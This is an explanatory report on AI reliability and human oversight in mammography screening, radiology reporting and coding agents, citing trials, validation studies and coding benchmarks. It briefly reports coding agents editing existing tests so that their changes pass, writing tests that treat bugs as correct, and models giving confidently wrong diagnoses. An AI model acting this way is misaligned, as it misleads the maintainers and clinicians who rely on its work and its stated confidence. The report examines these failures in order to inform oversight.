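# Reliability and human oversight of AI in coding, medical imaging and other narrow professional tasks

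## What do reliability and oversight mean for AI doing one professional task?

The reliability of an AI system is how consistently and predictably it does its task correctly, including when conditions change. Human oversight is any arrangement by which a person can check, correct, stop or take over from the system. The two are linked because organisations that give skilled work to AI usually count on a professional to catch its errors, and how many errors there are to catch depends on how reliable the system is.

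Much of the evidence comes from breast cancer screening and software development. Vara, a Berlin company that sells AI for reading mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), reports that more than 60% of Germany's organised screening programme runs on its platform. Programmers increasingly work with coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step software tasks by editing files and running commands and tests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller April 2026 survey in which 59% did.

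### A mammogram and a code change

In the MASAI trial, which ran inside Sweden's breast screening programme, commercial software scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk before a radiologist read it. Images scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A radiologist still looked at every image, and the software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading), as is usual in European programmes. About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, and reading work fell by 44%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

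The second example comes from Stephen Toub, an engineer who works on .NET, a platform that runs much business software. In a March 2026 post for Microsoft, Toub describes spending an hour of a child's birthday party using a phone to assign more than 20 items from the project's backlog to GitHub's Copilot coding agent. One item was an intermittent failure that occurred when several parts of a program used the same data at once. Toub suggested a cause, and the agent confirmed it, wrote a fix and added a test. Review took about ten minutes. Another item, a switch to a cryptography library built into Windows, was rejected after more than 20 rounds of changes.

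GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many projects keep their code, has a glossary that defines several terms used in software review. A project's code is stored in a repository. To change the code, a person or AI agent works on a branch, which is a parallel version, and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal that the project adopt the change. Maintainers, the people responsible for the project, read the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. If they accept the change, they merge the branch into the main code.

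An automated test runs a piece of code on a known input and checks whether the result matches the expected one. Many projects run all their tests whenever someone submits a change, a practice called continuous integration. Administrators can also block changes to the main branch until the required tests pass and the required reviewers approve. GitHub's *Deploying code* explains that merging often triggers the release to users. Maintainers can undo a merge with a second pull request that reverses the first, but radiologists can't undo a missed cancer, which can go on growing until the next screening round or until symptoms appear.

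Passing tests are limited evidence that an agent's change is correct, because the agent can write or edit the tests itself. Toub asked the agent to make the software reject a kind of search pattern that it had previously accepted. The agent made the change neatly and edited the existing tests to pass. When Toub read those edits, he saw that the old tests recorded a deliberate design decision, and he closed the request. Toub also warns that the agent can write tests that treat an existing bug as the correct result. This matters because test code made up 65.7% of the lines added by the agent's merged pull requests.

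### What makes a task narrow

A professional task is narrow when the input is of one known kind, the output takes one of a few agreed forms, and someone can later check whether the output was right. Breast cancer screening is a good example. The input is a mammogram, the output is a decision on whether to recall the woman for further examination, and most mistakes become apparent within two years.

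Coding fits less neatly, because the same agent in the same repository can get a narrow task or a wide one. Toub counted 878 pull requests that the agent opened in .NET's central repository between May 2025 and March 2026. Among those already decided, maintainers merged 84.7% of the ones that removed or tidied old code and 54.5% of the ones that tried to make the software faster. Toub thinks the agent does well when somebody can specify the change in advance, and badly when the work needs architectural judgement, as the cryptography item did. A merge shows that a maintainer accepted the change, not necessarily that it was correct, and the maintainers chose which tasks to give the agent. Even so, a team that relied on the overall merge rate of 67.9% would check the clean-up too much and the performance work too little.

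### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Averages mislead in a different way when the thing that matters is rare. Suppose that 1,000 women attend screening and 6 of them have cancer. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears. Take a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
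|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4.8 | 1.2 | 6 |
| No cancer | 14.9 | 979.1 | 994 |
| Total | 19.7 | 980.3 | 1,000 |

The test finds about 5 cancers and raises about 15 false alarms, so roughly one flag in four is a cancer. That fraction, 4.8 out of 19.7 or 24%, is the positive predictive value. In general, with p for the share of people who have the disease:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

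The value therefore depends on how common cancer is among the people tested, as well as on how good the test is. In a clinic where 60 women in 1,000 had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would yield 48 true flags and about 14 false ones, so more than three in four flags would be right.

In the screening example, accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 98.4%. A program that cleared every woman without looking at the images would score 99.4% and find no cancer. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared women who are free of cancer, is similarly misleading. It is 99.9%, but a woman already had a 99.4% chance of being free of cancer before the test. Anyone who wants to leave the normal scans to a machine has to look at the 1.2 cancers in the "cleared" column, which are hard to see from either percentage.

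The example is close to real results. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final analysis of the MASAI trial, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with double reading, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. To count the misses, they had to wait for interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The AI results are for radiologists working with the software, so they don't show how the software would have performed alone.

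The predictive value of a recall, meaning the share of recalled women who had cancer, was 28.3% in the Swedish AI group, 24.8% with double reading, and 17.9% with AI in a large German study. With AI, the German readers found slightly more cancers per 1,000 women than the Swedish readers (6.7 against 6.1), but they also recalled more women per 1,000 (about 37 against about 22). The two programmes strike a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms, so neither is plainly more accurate.

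### When conditions and people change the result

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it processes in use. Vara lists the usual causes in screening: new mammography machines, new sites with different ways of working, and a changing population, as when a programme opens to younger or older women. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, cite a breast MRI model with an AUC of 0.84 on a balanced set of scans and 0.72 on a set that resembled real screening. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random scan with cancer above a random scan without cancer. Guessing scores 0.5, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over chance.

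Working conditions also affect how well coding agents perform. When Toub's team first used Copilot's agent on .NET, the agent had no instructions for building the software, and a firewall blocked the components it needed. Maintainers accepted 38.1% of its pull requests from that period and 69% of the later ones. Toub attributes the increase more to preparation than to any improvement in the model, though the team was also learning which tasks to assign. A reliability figure applies to a system in a particular setting, so a hospital or company that uses a figure from elsewhere is assuming that its own setting is similar. To decide which cases it can leave to the system, the hospital or company must also know where the errors occur and whether the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right (calibration).

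Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. Schiaffino and colleagues reproduce two cases that suggest how strongly software can influence trained readers. Of fourteen radiologists who looked at the mammogram of a 71-year-old woman with cancer, 4 recalled her when they read alone and 11 did with AI support. For a healthy 62-year-old woman, the number who would have recalled her fell from 12 to 7 with AI support. The software helped in both cases, but an influence that large would do harm wherever the software was wrong. The cases were chosen as examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

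### Degrees of autonomy

For decades, engineers have ranked machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely controlled undersea work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a weak one that acts unsupervised.

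In imaging and coding, a person is "in the loop" when they approve each output before it takes effect, and "on the loop" when they watch the system and step in when needed.

| Field | Arrangement | What the AI does | What people do | Human position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging | Detection aid (CADe) | Marks a region | A radiologist reads every image and decides | In the loop |
| Imaging | Diagnosis aid (CADx) | Rates how suspicious a finding is | A radiologist reads every image and decides | In the loop |
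| Imaging | Triage | Sorts images by urgency or risk | At least one radiologist reads every image | In the loop |
| Imaging | Independent second reader | Gives its own verdict on every image | One radiologist also reads every image | In the loop |
| Imaging | Autonomous report | Reports clearly normal images itself | Radiologists read the rest and monitor the system | On the loop for the normal images |
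| Coding | Line suggestion | Proposes the next lines | A developer accepts or rejects them | In the loop |
| Coding | Approval of each step | Asks before each action | A developer answers each request | In the loop |
| Coding | Action under automated checks | Edits and runs commands within set limits | A developer watches and interrupts | On the loop |
| Coding | Finished work for review | Delivers a pull request | A maintainer reviews and merges it | On the loop during the work, in the loop at the merge |

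US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define the imaging terms. CADe stands for computer-aided detection and CADx for computer-aided diagnosis, and a further category covers products that do both. "Triage" has at least three meanings. Under the US definition, triage software alerts clinicians to urgent images, which changes the order in which cases are read but removes none from the queue. In MASAI, triage determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. In autonomous triage, the AI reports clearly normal scans and no radiologist reads them. Vara has obtained European certification for this arrangement.

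According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, was an independent reader rather than an aid. Radiologists read without knowing its result, and any examination above a preset risk score went to a consensus conference even if neither of them had flagged it. This design protects the first reading from automation bias but withholds help that might have improved it. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, thought AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but they still advised treating every commercial tool as an optional aid that a radiologist may overrule.

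In coding, a person has to check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes. When an agent asks to run a command, it shows a permission prompt, which is a request to approve one action. That action may delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the pull request, so carefully reviewing the finished code cannot replace checking the action. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that, of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

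Automated checks help only when they run. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 real coding sessions and estimated that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended with no independent verification after the last edit. The sample is small and the range of uncertainty is wide (17% to 36%).

How much autonomy an agent gets depends heavily on who is using it. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the independence they allowed in 11 activities, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1%. An agent's autonomy can also change from one action to the next. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that scores each action it proposes, using the developer's past approvals and refusals. Depending on the score, the agent goes ahead silently, goes ahead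 and records the action for later inspection, or stops to ask. The developer is therefore in the loop for some edits and on the loop for others within a single session.

When a coding agent delivers finished work, the human's role depends on how the change is merged. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that approval from the person who gave Copilot the task does not count towards a project's required reviews, so a project that requires reviews needs a second person to read the change. GitHub also lets projects merge a pull request automatically once it meets their requirements. If those requirements consist only of tests, this setting moves the maintainers from in the loop to on the loop, because nobody approves the change before it takes effect.

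## How well does AI read medical images in clinical use?

The strongest evidence that AI helps doctors read images comes from breast screening and colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel). Researchers have evaluated both in randomised trials, according to the narrative review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Two very large studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, examined AI in working breast screening programmes. Radiologists in both studies found more cancers with AI than without it, but MASAI does much more to rule out other explanations.

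### The Swedish trial and the "12% fewer" figure

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score, and only those with the top score of 10 went to two radiologists. Because the assignment was random, any difference in results comes from the reading method or from chance, and statistics can estimate how much chance could plausibly contribute.

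In the trial's early results, which covered the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Over the whole trial, they found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group after two years of follow-up. The rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, and their ratio of 0.88 is the source of the widely quoted claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12%.

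Gommers and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for this ratio of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with a true effect anywhere from roughly 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning that AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out a larger increase. It passed narrowly, since the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. The result does not prove a reduction, because that would require the whole interval to lie below 1.

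The p-value of 0.41 supports the same conclusion, because a gap at least this large would appear by chance about four times in ten if AI made no difference. Interval cancers are so rare that a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive tumours (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as description.

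Sensitivity rose from 73.8% (95% confidence interval 68.9% to 78.3%) without AI to 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) with it, a statistically significant increase, although interval cancers did not clearly fall. Researchers calculate sensitivity by dividing the cancers found at screening by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 of 6.76 without it. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women that radiologists found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000.

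The two groups were alike at the start, so the comparison group presumably had about as many of these extra cancers, most of which caused no symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have done any harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. The European panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is reasonable, but some small invasive cancers grow very slowly, and results from later screening rounds are needed to tell how many of these did.

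MASAI also tested one version of one product in one country. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI, 1.7, with the newer 2.1 on past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The old version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and the new version to 93.5%. The share of interval cancers given the top score did not improve (45.0% and 44.5%). Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the images of more than half of the women who later had an interval cancer, with either version.

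### The German study, where radiologists chose when to use AI

PRAIM was larger and more varied. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites, with 119 radiologists and mammography machines from five manufacturers. Two authors worked for Vara, which made the software.

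Vara's program tagged the least suspicious examinations, a little over half of the total, as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the images without help, and an alert appeared only if the radiologist had judged them unsuspicious. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 women turned out to have cancer, about one in eight of all the cancers found in the group.

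After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjustment was necessary because radiologists chose whether to open each examination in Vara's viewer or their usual software, rather than having it assigned at random, and they could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing. Some read all the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. As a result, the comparison group had a higher proportion of suspicious examinations than the AI group.

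Eisemann and colleagues call this "severe selection bias". They learned of it while they were still collecting data, and they changed their analysis plan. The new analysis gave each examination a weight, so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read the images and on whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The weighting changed the results considerably:

| | With AI | Without AI |
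|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer, as recorded | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Recalled women who had cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The AI group had more cancers with or without the adjustment. But the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment, because the recorded recall rate was 16% higher with AI.

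Weighting can balance only the factors that researchers recorded. If a radiologist glanced at an untagged image and chose the viewer based on how difficult the image looked, the groups would still differ after weighting. Eisemann and colleagues tested for leftover bias with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the method works. The difference was a reassuring 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test can't rule out a bias more than half the size of the reported effect. A randomised trial avoids this problem because random assignment balances unrecorded factors too.

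The benefit of detecting the extra cancers is also less certain in PRAIM than in MASAI. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never will. Detection of invasive cancer rose by 7.8%, but the confidence interval includes no change. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers. Eisemann and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity because they had no interval cancer results yet. Radiologists read every image in PRAIM, so the study did not test the autonomous triage that Vara now sells, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out.

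Even so, two different products in two countries led to higher detection, and PRAIM covered many more sites and machines than MASAI. AI support very likely helps radiologists find more breast cancers at screening. It is still unknown how many women live longer or have milder treatment as a result.

### New hospitals, new scanners and small groups of patients

External validation means testing a finished system on new patients, ideally at hospitals that weren't involved in building it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues did this for Google's mammography system in the UK's National Health Service in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026). The team, which included Google staff, ran the AI alone on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services and compared its results with those of the first radiologist or other specialist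 to read each mammogram.

The AI had a sensitivity of 54.1% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 43.7% and 95.2% for the first reader. The sensitivities look poor next to MASAI's because the UK screens women every three years, and Kelly and colleagues counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those found at the next round. Many of the later cancers may have been invisible or absent at the time of the original mammogram. When the researchers counted only the cancers detected at the original screening, the AI's sensitivity was 91.3%. That figure leaves out the cancers that the human readers missed, so we can't tell from it whether the AI would have missed them too.

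The AI flagged 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases, but the place where the cancer appeared in only 58%. A radiologist might well have dismissed a mark in the wrong place, so the share of these cancers caught early in practice would probably be lower than 25%.

The researchers then ran the system live at 12 London sites, on 9,266 examinations, without using its results in anyone's care. Like most such systems, it scores each examination and recommends recall if the score is above a chosen threshold. The team had set the threshold using mammograms from around 2016, and the live test took place in 2023. At one service the AI flagged 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader, and at the other it flagged 12.3%, compared with 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to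 6.7% and 10%, still above the readers' 4.7% at both services.

The AI distinguished cancers from healthy breasts equally well in the old and new data, with an AUC of 0.98 in both. But its scores had shifted overall, so a threshold that suited the old images was wrong for the new ones. New equipment can cause this kind of shift. In the older data, the AI recommended recall for 6.3% of women imaged on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer model from the same manufacturer. A hospital may therefore get twice as many false alarms as it expected from a system with an excellent published AUC.

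An excess of recalls shows up within days, but an excess of missed cancers takes much longer to notice. The London test included only 73 cancers that screening detected, and interval cancers emerge over years. Kelly and colleagues also saw large swings from week to week in both the AI's results and the human readers', which makes a gradual decline hard to spot. (How hospitals can monitor for it is a matter for the section on autonomous reporting.)

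Accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups of patients. In their study of 116,000 women, Kelly and colleagues found no notable differences between the AI and the first reader by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, although the AI flagged Asian women and women in their fifties somewhat too readily at some thresholds. But the study included only 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, of whom about 20 would have had cancer at the overall rate of 1.7%. The AI's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points below the reader's, with a confidence interval from 16 points below to no difference. With so few cancers, the study can't establish whether the AI is much less sensitive than the reader for these women or equally sensitive, and therefore can't show that it works equally well for everyone.

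### False alarms cost time

Someone has to examine every false alarm. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI, ordinary human readings fell by 46%, but arbitrations, in which further experts settle a disagreement, rose by 60%. Total reading time still fell by 32%. The financial saving might be smaller, because some services use radiographers for ordinary readings but not for arbitration.

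In PRAIM, the median reading time was 16 seconds for an examination tagged as normal, 30 seconds for one with no tag and 99 seconds for one in the safety-net group. Safety-net examinations are harder to read anyway, so the alerts explain only part of the extra time. About one alert in eleven led to a cancer diagnosis, which seems well worth a minute of a radiologist's attention.

AI can help less outside screening, where a scan may show dozens of different problems. RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023) describes a comparison of four commercial tools with 72 radiologists on 2,040 chest X-rays. The tools missed about as many findings as the radiologists but raised more false alarms. Three years later, radiologists still complain about false alarms. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology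 News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because they must work out which detections are true.

Part of the difficulty is that false alarms add up when a hospital runs several single-disease tools on each scan. If ten tools each have a specificity of 95% and their errors are independent, a healthy patient has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Adding more tools raises that chance, which is one reason developers have turned to systems that read the whole image at once.

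### From detecting one disease to drafting the report

A radiologist's report lists the findings in the images and their locations, then gives an overall impression for the doctor who ordered the scan. According to Jeff Chang, co-founder of Rad AI, reporting takes 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. Rad AI's product writes the impression from findings the radiologist has already dictated, so the radiologist still does all the image reading. Newer systems draft the findings from the images themselves. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of one such system, describes a model that also uses earlier scans and the patient's clinical details. Its survey of the field since 2020 shows that most imaging models handle only one type of image, very often the chest X-ray.

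A draft report can contain more kinds of error than a screening result. It can omit a finding, invent one, put it on the wrong side of the body or misstate its severity. A single sensitivity figure doesn't cover all of these errors, so researchers often ask other radiologists to grade the finished report.

Aidoc, which sells imaging AI to hospitals, used this method to test First Read, which drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. The product is still investigational. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports the preliminary results, which Aidoc released on 30 November. Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had involved the AI. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest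 X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

If the results hold up, First Read would prevent about one significant discrepancy in every 50 CT reports and one in every 67 chest X-ray reports, a substantial gain at the scale of a hospital. But a discrepancy is a disagreement between two radiologists, and sometimes the reviewer is wrong. MASAI had a more reliable standard, because cancers that screening missed were eventually diagnosed. First Read's comparison also depends on which radiologists used the AI and on which cases, and PRAIM shows how much that can matter.

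The figures are also for reports that a radiologist had checked and signed. They don't measure how many errors the drafts contained before that check, which a hospital would need to know before it let radiologists check them less closely.

### General-purpose models on radiology images

Doctors and patients also give medical images to the general-purpose AI models behind popular chatbots, which were not built for radiology. These models have improved very quickly. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested five models on 50 difficult cases, and the best, GPT-5, diagnosed 30% correctly, compared with 45% for trainee radiologists and 83% for qualified radiologists. Two months later, the same researchers reported 51% for a newer Google model in CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The cases were deliberately hard, so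 these percentages don't measure accuracy in everyday work.

The second version of the test, released in 2026, has 200 cases and takes confidence into account. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, an answer given with full confidence earns 10 points if it is correct and loses 10 if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum score is 2,000. A model that answered every case with full confidence and got 120 right would score 400. If it instead answered "I don't know" on the 80 it got wrong, it would score 1,200.

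Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone the gap was much smaller, and Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. By mid-2026 the leading models could name the right diagnosis in hard cases nearly as often as specialists, but their stated confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models trained specifically for medicine did worse. These models attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

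Confidence can be a problem on simpler tasks too. In *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (November 2026), Erickson and Salehi tested five downloadable models at the Mayo Clinic on seven radiology tasks, three with text and four with images. The models gave quick answers with probabilities but no written reasoning. Erickson and Salehi conclude that such models can perform important radiology tasks with high accuracy and at low cost, but that each hospital would have to recalibrate the probabilities on its own cases before relying on them. This resembles the threshold problem Google's system had in London.

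Performance also varies greatly with the type of task. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose models in September 2026. On understanding medical images, Astra scored 86.0, and the best earlier model they used for comparison scored 81.5. On marking the location of something in a flat medical image, Astra scored 61.5 and the comparison model 81.8. In three-dimensional scans, Astra scored 73.9 and the comparison model 59.4. On microscopy and pathology, Astra scored 23.8, the comparison model 57.1 and people 82.0. Astra could often outline a cell nucleus accurately but had trouble identifying its type.

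General-purpose models may adapt better than specialised ones when conditions change. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could check that two medical images line up correctly. Smaller models that the researchers had trained for this task matched or beat the leading general-purpose models on familiar data, but their performance fell much more in unfamiliar settings. Checking alignment is a quality-control task far simpler than diagnosis, so the result is only a hint that general-purpose models might cope better with new hospitals and scanners.

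### Rare findings and misleading cues

An average score can hide failures on unusual cases because those cases are rare. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, collected 32 real cases, each with a feature that tends to defeat simple pattern-matching, and had experts grade the answers of seven leading models against what had happened to the patient. They report that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". Such a model could correctly report a broken rib but fail to mention a small tumour beside it. The study does not show how common this type of error is, because the sample is small and the cases were chosen for difficulty. One of the researchers also works for a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the cases.

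A model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. If most of the X-rays with a certain disease in its training data came from one hospital's portable machine, it may learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. It will then do well on more images from that hospital and badly elsewhere. A model can similarly guess from the accompanying text, because a question about pneumonia is more likely to come with an X-ray that shows pneumonia. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, using text-only models as a control, and found that they sometimes did not need the image. A hospital can run a simple version of this check before it buys a system by removing the image or swapping in another patient's and counting how often the answer stays the same.

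## How good is the code that AI agents write?

Software developers, unlike radiologists, can check an agent's work by running it. Most published scores for coding agents depend on this. A benchmark gives the agent a fixed set of problems, and the score is the share of problems for which its code passes automated tests. Much of the code that passes would still not satisfy a maintainer reading a pull request, who also wants to know whether the change fits the project, whether it breaks something the tests don't cover and whether other people will be able to maintain it.

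### From passing tests to being merged

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of this gap. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem comes from a project's history and has a human-written fix that the project merged. METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each one.

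The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and would have merged only 68%. Some of these refusals were probably a matter of taste, because the maintainers judged about 85% of the human fixes to be at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's work 34% of the time, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

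The merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterward. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on a little under 60% of the problems and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for how often they rejected human work.

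The adjustment is rough. Reviewers may have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the human rate and make the agents look worse by comparison. But METR made the agents look better by telling reviewers to ignore missing tests, even though many projects would insist on having them.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a change. Some changes were long-winded, ignored the project's conventions or were otherwise poorly written. Others broke code elsewhere in the project. The most serious failures were changes that passed the tests but did not fix the reported problem or had bugs of their own.

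Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Claude 4 Opus's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but Claude 4 Opus wrote working code of poor quality for many of the problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the reviewer's comments. Microsoft's .NET maintainers, who could ask their agent for revisions, merged most of its pull requests.

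The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from late 2025. METR found weak signs that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis included only models that were the best available when released. The difference therefore can't reliably predict how today's agents would do.

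### Faults in the benchmarks

A benchmark's tests can themselves be wrong. After finding serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. The leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the successor too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes four common faults:

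| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the instructions never mentioned | Correct code fails |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests check a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer | Good code fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete code passes |
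| Misleading instructions | The instructions point towards behaviour that the tests reject | Code that follows the instructions fails |

An automated filter first flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers also reviewed the suspect tasks, five to a task, and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the tasks the filter had not flagged.

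These faults make high scores hard to interpret. If the engineers were right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 66%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks worth at least 14 percentage points. Low-coverage tests could explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. For the rest, the model presumably happened to write what the tests required or had seen the published fix during training, and neither is evidence of skill that would carry over to a new project.

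### FrontierCode and the standard of a mergeable change

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, released a benchmark in June 2026 that tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately short, so the agent has to use the existing code to work out much of what the maintainer wants.

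For each task, the maintainer lists the criteria that a good change should meet and gives each a weight. Some are blockers, which means that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. The score for one attempt is:

score = 0 if the change fails any blocker; otherwise, the weight of the criteria it meets ÷ the weight of all the criteria

Suppose the blockers carry 60 of 100 points. A change that meets all of them and earns half of the remaining points scores 80%, but a change that misses only one blocker scores zero.

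Ordinary tests check whether the code works, and an AI model grades qualities such as readability. Other checks limit how much of the project the agent may alter. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. Those tests must fail, because a test that passes there can't detect the fault. This guards against the bug-preserving tests that Toub warned about.

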